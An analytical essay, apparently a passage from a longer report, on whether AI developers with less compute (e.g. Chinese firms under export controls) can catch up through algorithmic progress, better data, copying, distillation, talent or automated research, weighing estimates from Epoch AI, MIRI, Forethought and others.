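The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others, who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year, which people usually round to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

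The 2024 paper covers only pretraining, and its data end before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, which Ho made in February 2026, covers all training, including post-training. Ho reached it by judgment after surveying existing estimates, and joked that it might change from day to day.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives a much higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year. It measures how quickly developers learn to reach a *known* level of capability with less compute. For each level, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gives 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average gives about 60-fold. Overall, MIRI expected 20-fold progress in the following year, with an 80% interval from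 twofold to 200-fold.

The last column below shows how long a follower with a tenth of the compute used for a given model would have to wait to match that model, if the follower's compute did not grow.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 28 months |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | All training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 12 months (40 to 7) |
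| MIRI, December 2025 | Catching up with a known level | 16× to 60× | 10 to 7 months |

Part of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. The first row leaves out reasoning techniques, which alone may have been worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier, because a follower knows that the goal is possible and can train on the outputs of models that have already reached it. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a single range of threefold to 60-fold. The upper end is relevant to the paper's warning that dangerous models will become cheap to reproduce, but it would exaggerate how fast the leader's own software improves.

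The methods are also fragile. Epoch AI notes that fitting lines through a handful of record-setting models occasionally produces absurd estimates, such as efficiency gains of 30,000-fold a year. Ho and colleagues used this approach only to check their main estimate for recent models, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives as about sixfold. Developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks, so some apparent efficiency gains may not carry over to other work.

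Statistical models that use more of the data have a different weakness. They usually assume that every company has equally good software at any given time, and estimate software progress by dividing the yearly improvement in performance by the improvement that comes from scale. If the data understate the benefit of scale, the result is too high. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) compares the 2024 estimate with experiments that keep algorithms fixed, and suggests as a first approximation that the estimate overstates the rate of progress by a factor of nine. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate by nine would reduce the yearly gain from 2.7-fold to about 12%.

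A direct comparison makes such slow progress hard to believe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI estimates software progress at two- to fivefold a year, based on this pair and on how scores rise with compute in other GPT models. "Several times a year" is probably right, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure.

### Gains that grow with compute

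If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have increased about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. One explanation is that some improvements help far more in large training runs than in small ones, so a few old ideas whose benefits increase as runs grow may look like a stream of new ones.

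In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of the gains by retraining small language models with individual innovations removed. Each innovation reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of four, and the gains did not multiply. Judging by their separate effects, four improvements to the transformer should together have reduced the compute needed 3.4-fold, but reversing all four at once increased it only 1.3-fold.

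By contrast, the transformer's advantage over the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older design in the earlier comparison, grew with compute, from 6.3-fold at about 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, each design's reducible loss follows a straight line as compute grows. An improvement that is equally useful at every scale shifts the line sideways, and both developers save the same proportion of their compute. The transformer's line is also steeper. In the fits that Gundlach and colleagues report, reducible loss falls as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers. A tenfold deficit therefore has a different cost on each line:

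| Design both developers use | Follower's reducible loss compared with the leader's |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 17% higher |
| Transformer | 24% higher |

With these slopes, the transformer's efficiency gain rises 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If switching from LSTMs to transformers gives the follower a 100-fold gain, it gives the leader, who has ten times the compute, a gain of about 240-fold. The leader's advantage, measured in the compute that LSTMs would need to match each developer's transformers, therefore grows from 10-fold to 24-fold, although both developers have adopted the same invention.

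The follower could still catch up with ten times as many chips, since it now uses transformers too. But the deficit costs it more capability than before, and the lag can be longer than the usual formula implies. Suppose an analyst measures threefold yearly software progress, but all of it comes from moving along a steeper line as training runs grow. Once both developers are on that line, they advance only by adding compute. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, the follower is 20 months behind. The usual formula gives 11 months because it counts software as a separate source of progress.

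The choice of baseline can also create the appearance of progress. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same improved design. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary transformers.

Ho's 2024 paper implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, of which Gundlach and colleagues can account for 6,930-fold. About 2,700-fold came from the move to transformers and the rebalancing of model size and data after Chinchilla, two changes whose value depends on scale. The other innovations they examined together multiplied efficiency by only about 2.6.

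Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that from 2017 to 2025, the measured gain was 21,400-fold along the path of rising compute, but only 155-fold for a developer that stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The analysis counts mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought adds that their advantage probably also grows with scale. One study puts this advantage at sevenfold for 10^22 FLOP and another at 20-fold for 10^20 FLOP. The studies disagree about its size, but both found that it increases with compute.

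Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a developer's compute limits how much it can gain from better algorithms. Suppose the leader has 1,000 units of compute and the follower has 100, and an algorithm can multiply the value of a developer's compute by at most the number of units it has. An algorithm that offers a 50-fold gain helps both equally, so the leader's advantage stays tenfold. If the algorithm offers a 1,000-fold gain, the leader gets all of it but the follower gets only 100-fold, so the leader's effective advantage grows to 100-fold. They also note that a developer facing a lasting shortage might look for algorithms that work especially well in small runs.

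The evidence for large scale-dependent gains relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP for transformers and below 10^17 for LSTMs, while the totals apply at around 10^23. In a revised calculation, the total gain by 2023 falls from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. Changing the difference between the transformer and LSTM slopes by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the lines still match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, which few people have attempted at large sizes.

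A past gain of this kind does not guarantee another. Chinese and US developers have all used transformers for years, so the switch gives the leader no new advantage. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

### Improvements that help small models

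In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters to see which innovations need large amounts of compute. The table shows how efficiently each version reached a given loss, where 1 means no change from the baseline.

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
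| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first two changes stabilise training and help the model track word order. FlashAttention saves time by using the chip's memory better, but it hardly reduces the amount of arithmetic. The last two cut the work or memory needed to relate each word to earlier ones. They made the smaller model less efficient and had little effect on the larger one, which is consistent with the idea that they help only at scale.

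Sanderson and colleagues classify the first group as independent of compute. But the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If the gain kept falling at larger sizes, these changes would help a follower more than a leader, and the ratio between them would shrink. Two model sizes are far too few to establish a trend, especially since the researchers stopped each run after 50,000 of the about 600,000 steps that full training would have taken.

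Some results also look inconsistent. At 110 million parameters, sparse attention reached a much lower loss than the baseline in the same number of steps, which should have given it a score above 1.

Sanderson and colleagues rightly conclude that hardware controls cannot stop all progress, because a country with frozen compute could still find better algorithms. But a follower can keep improving and still fall further behind. Their survey of past research suggests that the biggest advances tend to need more compute. They estimate the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold, compared with about 1.7-fold for each of the two small changes at the top of the table.

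### Better data

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from data. Epoch AI describes the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument for this. Developers used to train on mostly unprocessed web pages, but they now filter and mix their data carefully and add large amounts of synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want their models to do. They also spend heavily on data, and Surge AI, one supplier, had more than $1 billion in revenue. A model trained on material close to its intended tasks can reach a given score with much less compute, even if its design hasn't changed.

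*pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a direct test in which researchers used up to 10^19 FLOP to train small models with different combinations of public datasets, model designs and training methods from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, switching from 2019 to 2025 data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching to the newer designs and methods helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Making both changes was equivalent to only about a 15-fold increase, well short of the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied.

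A 15-fold gain over six years is about 1.6-fold a year, much less than the usual estimate of threefold. The researchers suggest that their models were too small to benefit from improvements that matter at scale. Their tests also favour clean English prose, so a dataset full of legal opinions and computer code looked worse than it might on other tasks. They left out human-written training examples and synthetic data, both of which feature in Millidge's argument.

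Followers can download the same public datasets, so this source of efficiency often helps both sides. Filtering may even help a follower more, because a small model has limited capacity and learns more from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb lower-quality text without much harm. A leader that filters too strictly also runs out of data and has to repeat it, and each repetition is less useful.

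*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) measured this effect in models that learn to match images with text. With the smallest compute budget, keeping only the best 10–20% of the data worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. As the budget grew up to 20-fold, stricter filtering lost its advantage because the models saw the same examples too often. According to Forethought's summary, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Some of the points at which unfiltered data overtakes filtered data are extrapolations, and in a few cases with 80-million-parameter models the researchers predicted no such point.

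If strict filtering tripled a follower's efficiency but raised the leader's only 1.5-fold, the leader's tenfold advantage in effective compute would fall to fivefold. Those gains are invented for illustration, however, and a Chinese developer with a tenth of a leader's compute may still train with around 10^25 FLOP, a million times more than the experiments in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. At that scale, both developers may already be past the point where strict filtering helps.

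### Copying methods

A follower can skip some research by copying what leaders have discovered. Some developers released reasoning models soon after OpenAI's o1 and used much less compute to train them. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total and guesses that o1 took about ten times as much.

But copying alone mostly makes the follower's software as good as the leader's, which leaves the original ratio of ten. Copying would reduce the ratio below ten only if it gave the follower methods that the leader lacks or cannot use as effectively.

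In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho points out that US companies also read the research that poorer developers publish and can hire their staff, so they can benefit from efficient Chinese designs just as DeepSeek benefited from OpenAI's reasoning models. A shortage of compute may push followers to try riskier ways of saving it, but Ho doubts that they find new methods faster, partly because testing methods also takes compute.

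Followers still need a lot of compute for research, even when they can copy others' methods. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Developers have to test even a well-documented method on their own models and data. Ho therefore doubts that imitation favours followers enough to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

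### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation gives a follower part of the benefit of the leader's strong model without the expense of training it. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the BERT language model with 3% of the original training compute. A company that trains both models still has to pay for the first, but a follower that learns from someone else's model doesn't, so the saving can reduce the compute ratio.

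Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Much of the public evidence on how well distillation works, however, comes from DeepSeek's own R1. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller Qwen2.5 models, with these results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
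| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it does little better than the 25% expected from guessing. According to Epoch AI, distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and more than a hundred times on MATH. Looking only at mathematics could therefore lead someone to overestimate how easily distillation makes up for a tenfold compute deficit.

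The additional training takes very little compute. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. One pass through that much text with the 32-billion-parameter model requires about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 540 hours on a single H800 running at 40% of its rated speed. The RL that produced R1 took 147,000 chip-hours. But this comparison leaves out the Qwen models' pretraining, which Alibaba had already done. A follower still needs a good pretrained model before it can learn much from a stronger one.

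Evidence across a wider range of tasks suggests a smaller saving. Olmo 3 outperformed the best other open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. In one comparison, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Mini models do considerably worse on some other tests, however, especially those that require broad knowledge. Fewer tokens or parameters do not translate exactly into less compute, so Epoch AI treats these cases as weak evidence that distillation reduces compute needs several-fold.

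More data might help. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek needed to distill R1. But imitation is unlikely to replace large-scale RL, so the follower will probably still need compute for it. Ho guesses that, overall, distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" without closing it.

Distillation also can't easily make a follower's model better than the model it learns from. The follower has to wait for access to the leader's model, then collect outputs and train its own model on them. A leader can lengthen this delay by reserving its best model for its own staff or selected customers.

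### What borrowing does to the lag

If distillation cuts the effective ratio from 10 to 3, the follower's lag falls from 11 months to about five, given that effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Based on the slope from the comparison of 809 models, when the leader scored 80% on MMLU-Pro, the follower would score about 73% instead of 64%.

If the follower also gets the leader's other methods six months late, about half the benefit disappears:

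| Follower's position | Lag |
|---|---|
| Tenfold ratio, methods shared immediately | 11 months |
| Effective ratio of 3, methods shared immediately | 5 months |
| Effective ratio of 3, methods shared after six months | 8 months |

These figures assume software progress of threefold per year. Using MIRI's 16- to 60-fold instead would count distillation twice, because those rates already include the savings followers make by learning from stronger models.

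A follower that relies on distillation could also lose access to the leader's models. If the leader blocked access completely, the follower would keep its existing models, but new ones trained with a tenth of the leader's compute would be no better for almost six months. By then its lag would be back to 11 months. A partial block would have a smaller effect, since the follower could still learn from other companies' models or from outputs it had already collected.

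Even successful distillation does not close the gap in serving users. The follower can run a small distilled model with little compute, but the leader can distill its own models and do the same.

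## Whether researchers and data can replace compute

A developer short of chips can run fewer of the experiments that improve its software, but it could try to compensate by hiring more or better researchers or collecting better data. Whether this helps depends on how easily researchers and data can replace compute.

### How researchers and compute combine

Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Let E be the compute a developer spends on experiments, L the number of its researchers, and G(E, L) the research effort that the two produce together. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use an equation of this form for the growth of software efficiency, A:

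**dA/dt = θ × A^φ × G(E, L)^λ**

Here θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, and λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

The simplest choice for G is the Cobb-Douglas form:

**G = E^γ × L^(1−γ)**

A 1% cut in compute then always lowers research effort by about γ%. More researchers can make up for any loss of compute, though a large loss requires a great many.

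The constant-elasticity form is more general:

**G = [γ × E^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ**

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, they are substitutes, and research can continue with only one of them. Below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits research effort however many people the developer hires.

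Suppose a developer starts with E and L both equal to 1 and γ equal to 0.5, then loses four-fifths of its experiment compute, so E falls to 0.2. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and research effort falls to 1 / (0.5 × 5 + 0.5), or a third of its old level. An unlimited number of researchers would remove only the last term in the brackets, which would raise effort to 40% of its old level.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort after the cut | Researchers needed to restore it |
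|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 54% | 2.2 times as many |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 45% | 5 times as many |
| 0.83 | 42% | 11 times as many |
| 0.5 | 33% | no number is enough |
| 0 | 20% | no number is enough |

The immediate loss of capability is fairly similar in the first three rows, but the developer's chance of making up for the compute shortage by hiring researchers varies much more.

The result also depends on the weight given to compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute at about two-thirds of OpenAI's research input, based on compute's share of research spending. With that weight, the Cobb-Douglas form gives a fall to 34%, and the developer would need 25 times as many researchers to recover.

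### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will shift towards whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

**ln(E / L) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant**

Here w is a researcher's pay and r is the price of a unit of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and the companies increased their compute per employee enough to give an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

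Larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu also measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its training runs. This lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which researchers and experiments would be perfect complements.

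Both estimates reflect compute's growing share of research spending. The price of a FLOP was falling, and an input that gets cheaper takes a larger share of spending only if companies use it to replace the other input, in this case researchers. But a near-frontier experiment was getting more expensive, because training runs grew faster than the price of computation fell. An input that gets more expensive takes a larger share only if companies find it hard to replace.

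The data are too weak to settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate also depends on the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 using only the years from 2020, and to 0.89, just on the complements side, with a different calculation of compute prices. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

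Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a study of US manufacturing that puts the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 0.7. If that figure applied to AI research, with researchers and compute weighted equally, unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold without more compute. Forethought finds such a low limit implausible because AI researchers can run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the training process, options with no real equivalent in a factory. It guesses that σ for AI research is between about 0.83 and 1.

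Forethought also points out that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago, because training runs grew much faster than the total stock of AI chips. If the number of such experiments strictly limited software progress, that progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did.

Under the near-frontier version, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute for both training and experiments can run as many experiments close to the size of its own training runs as the leader can run close to the size of its own. The developer's research on models of that size need not be slower. The shortage slows research only if the developer cuts experiments more than training. The follower in the first example did cut experiments more, with 6 units for its main training run and 4 for everything else, against the leader's 20 and 80. Even if all of the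 remaining compute went to experiments, the follower could run only a sixth as many experiments close to the size of its main run as the leader could.

### How much compute an invention takes

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and estimated the compute used for the original paper on each.

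Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The researchers who invented the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Nine innovations took almost no compute to test because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though some of these required a lot of hardware. About half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with hardware no faster than eight H100s.

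Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow innovation dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. Large Chinese companies certainly have far more than eight H100s. But the catalogue shows which innovations a cap would have ruled out, not how quickly a developer with less compute would find them. It covers published successes and leaves out failed experiments, as well as much of the later testing at larger scales, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says requires substantial compute. It also counts every innovation equally, although two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and data, account for most of the measured gain in efficiency. The transformer took little compute to invent, but the Chinchilla result required training more than 400 models.

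The compute needed to develop an innovation is also growing. Among innovations that took a significant amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, which would need a month for the work at 40% of their rated speed. A company with 10,000 of these chips could run ten such projects at a time if it used the chips for nothing else.

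In a reply to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that with the same human researchers, a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. His guess assumes a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of about 0.5, which would slow progress by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of 5. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also assumes a square-root relationship rather than measuring it, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace in its model.

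Barnett and Greenblatt could both be right about what is possible and how fast it happens. A developer with a fifth of the compute might still be able to make nearly every kind of invention, but half as often.

### When slower compute growth slows software

Whitfill and colleagues took the dependence on compute to its limit in their forecast of time horizons. Their model has two equations, where C is training compute:

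**time horizon = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

The first is the assumption behind the lag formula, with the time horizon as the measure of capability. In the second, experiment compute is the only input to research, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. The growth rate of software therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute, and the time horizon follows:

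**growth of time horizon = elasticity × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)**

If a developer splits its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, training compute (C) and experiment compute (E) grow at the same rate. Halving that rate halves the growth of the time horizon, because software progress slows along with the growth of training compute.

To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each include models of several sizes built with nearly the same methods. The theory predicts that, on logarithmic scales, time horizon should rise with training compute along straight lines of equal slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after they corrected for Meta's use of the same training text for every size of Llama, though the lines still bent slightly at the top.

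This supports the first equation, but it can't show that experiment compute drives software, because methods barely change within a family. The researchers also inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this projection, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. When the researchers allowed for the slight bend in the lines, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Horizons have since grown faster than the trend these projections started from, so the projected years themselves are out of date.

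Adding researchers (L) as a second input changes E^λ to (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ. The 45% fall in the growth of time horizons, mentioned earlier, assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while the growth of its compute halves. The calculation sets α, the exponent on researchers, to 0.67, but Ho and Whitfill, its source, give 0.67 as the share of compute. With the shares corrected, and assuming compute grew fourfold a year before the slowdown, the fall is about 47%.

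All of this applies to a developer or industry that has to make its own discoveries. Suppose a follower has always had a tenth of the leader's compute for both training and experiments. If it could learn nothing from outside, it would now be where the leader was when the leader had a tenth of its present compute. That was 20 months ago if the leader's compute grows fourfold a year. If the follower instead had immediate access to the leader's software, which improves threefold a year, it would be only 11 months behind.

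Imported ideas reduce a slowdown in the same way. If the follower's compute only doubles each year, its own research would improve software about 1.7-fold a year, and its effective compute would grow 3.5-fold. With the leader's software, its effective compute would grow sixfold. Measured in logarithms, that is 72% of the leader's pace instead of half. The follower's training runs would still be too small, and the benefit would last only as long as it could get the leader's methods.

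### How far talent can help

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a defence of the group's AI 2027 scenario, considers the argument that China's researchers could make up for its shortage of chips. China has four times the population of the United States and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering, though the United States recruits from around the world. The group is unsure which country has more talent, but assumes for the sake of argument that China has a two- to fourfold advantage.

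It gives three reasons why this would not be enough. Algorithmic secrets leak, so neither country can keep a large lead in software. The United States is probably ahead in software anyway. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In the group's model of automated research, 1,000 times as much talent, all of it as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold, so it argues that a two- to fourfold advantage would make little difference.

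The last step is weaker than it seems. A 25-fold speed-up from 1,000 times the talent implies an average exponent of about 0.47. At that exponent, doubling the talent makes research 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes research 1.9 times as fast, which would nearly cancel the slowdown Greenblatt expects from a fivefold cut in compute. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one-third for researchers, the gains are smaller but still noticeable, at 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold.

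The group's conclusion is stronger than this argument for it, because a follower also has to train its models with less compute. To cancel a tenfold compute deficit in both experiments and training, it would need software ten times as efficient as the leader's. This would take about 1,300 times as many researchers in a Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights and Ho and Whitfill's estimate of the returns to research. The leader would also have to be unable to copy the results.

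The quality of the best researchers may matter more than the number of researchers, though. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If they are right, a country with an unusually large share of the best researchers could offset a large shortage of experiment compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts the number of people who matter to frontier development at perhaps thousands or tens of thousands, so a country's population and number of doctorates are poor guides to whether McGuire is right that China is level or ahead in talent.

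The best mix of researchers and compute also depends on what each costs. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. If σ is 1, a company should then employ 1.6 times as many researchers per unit of compute as it would without the controls. If σ is 2.58, it should employ 3.4 times as many, and if σ is close to zero, it gains nothing by changing the mix. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, so cheaper researchers would free a fair amount of money for chips, if the company can buy them.

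Migration can move talent quickly in either direction. Researchers who change employers also bring knowledge of their old employer's methods, and AI Futures Project describes companies that offer rivals' staff higher salaries partly to get that knowledge. One reader replied that news of US deportations could persuade talented foreigners to go elsewhere. Even a few departures could matter if the best researchers are as valuable as the survey suggests.

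### Data that people make and data that chips make

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs that drive frontier progress. A developer can obtain some kinds of data without using chips. Experts can write worked solutions for a model to imitate, and engineers can build RL environments, the software in which a model attempts its tasks. A country with many programmers and scientists could produce a lot of both. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, so it is hard to tell whether Chinese developers have an advantage.

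However, attempting tasks takes compute. A follower with twice as many tasks as the leader but a tenth of the RL compute could make only a twentieth as many attempts at each task. Better-chosen tasks would waste fewer attempts, but beyond that, more tasks would help little without more chips.

Synthetic data takes compute to produce. Generating a token requires about a third as much arithmetic as training a model of the same size on it. Using a model to generate all the pretraining text for a successor of equal size therefore adds about a third to the pretraining compute. If the developer keeps only the best tenth of the text, generating all of it takes more than three times as much compute as training on the part that is kept. A follower can at least generate the text on weaker chips, as with RL attempts.

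People may also become less able to supply the data models need. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. They add that humans may struggle to write useful demonstrations for models that surpass them. In mathematics and programming, RL already replaces much human data with compute, but a follower short of chips needs a substitute for compute.

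A follower may do better in other fields. Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology, for example, might depend on slow and expensive feedback from the real world. A country with more laboratories could collect more of this feedback, however many chips it had. Greenblatt agrees that a compute cut would do less harm if outside data were the main limit on progress, but doubts that this makes much difference. A developer with more compute can serve more users and run more agents, and both bring in data.

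### When compute becomes labour

So far, compute and researchers have been separate inputs. Once AI can do research, a developer can turn one into the other. Whitfill and Wu write the total research workforce as

**L = H + A × K / c**

where H is the number of human researchers, K is inference compute and c is the compute it takes to run one AI researcher. Better software, A, lets the same chips run more of them. As *From AGI to ASI* points out, adding chips is much faster and cheaper than training people, which takes years.

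This removes the follower's main way around a compute shortage. If AI does all the research, an advantage in human talent no longer helps. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute can run a tenth as many experiments and, if its software is equally efficient, a tenth as many AI researchers. Its research effort is then a tenth of the leader's whatever the value of σ, because both inputs shrink by the same proportion.

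Progress should slow by somewhat less than the cut in compute, since a large workforce duplicates more of its work than a small one. Greenblatt guesses that with five times less compute, fully automated research would progress about 3.5 times slower, compared with two times slower for human researchers. The calculation adds an exponent of about 0.25 for the lost AI researchers to the 0.5 for lost experiments, which gives 5^0.75, or about 3.3. Greenblatt rounds up because less compute might also make the AI researchers slower or less capable. For a tenfold cut, the same exponents give a slowdown of 3.2 times with human researchers and 5.6 times with AI researchers.

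Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. If future models are as good as human experts and need no more compute to run than today's, that is enough for 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. A follower with a tenth of the compute could still run 2 million. Both would have more AI researchers than their compute for experiments could keep busy, so the follower's compute deficit would mainly limit its experiments.

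*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a set of complementary tasks, where only more capable AI reduces the share that humans must do. More copies of a weak AI model would soon run into tasks that none of them can do. A follower whose AI models trail the leader's would therefore depend on its human researchers for longer.

Automation of AI research advanced quickly in 2026. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though it did not give the starting share. It is less clear how much faster research has become. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers reported 1.4- to 2-fold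 gains. They also cite one in which Anthropic's staff reported about fourfold gains, but consider that figure very likely too high.

They convert the fourfold figure into a gain of about 9% in research productivity for each point on the ECI. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about 8 points, so a follower limited to open models would have researchers about half as productive as the leader's. The 9% is probably an overestimate, so the actual productivity gap is probably smaller.

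*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured how well AI can use limited experiment compute. An AI model or a human expert designed experiments for eight research problems, and the same coding agent carried them out on a single H100. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experiment time as the best human experts to reach the same results, a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

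More thinking can also replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with experiment compute, at 53% higher cost, though the uncertainty interval included no improvement. A follower with plenty of chips suited to inference but few for training could still find this worthwhile.

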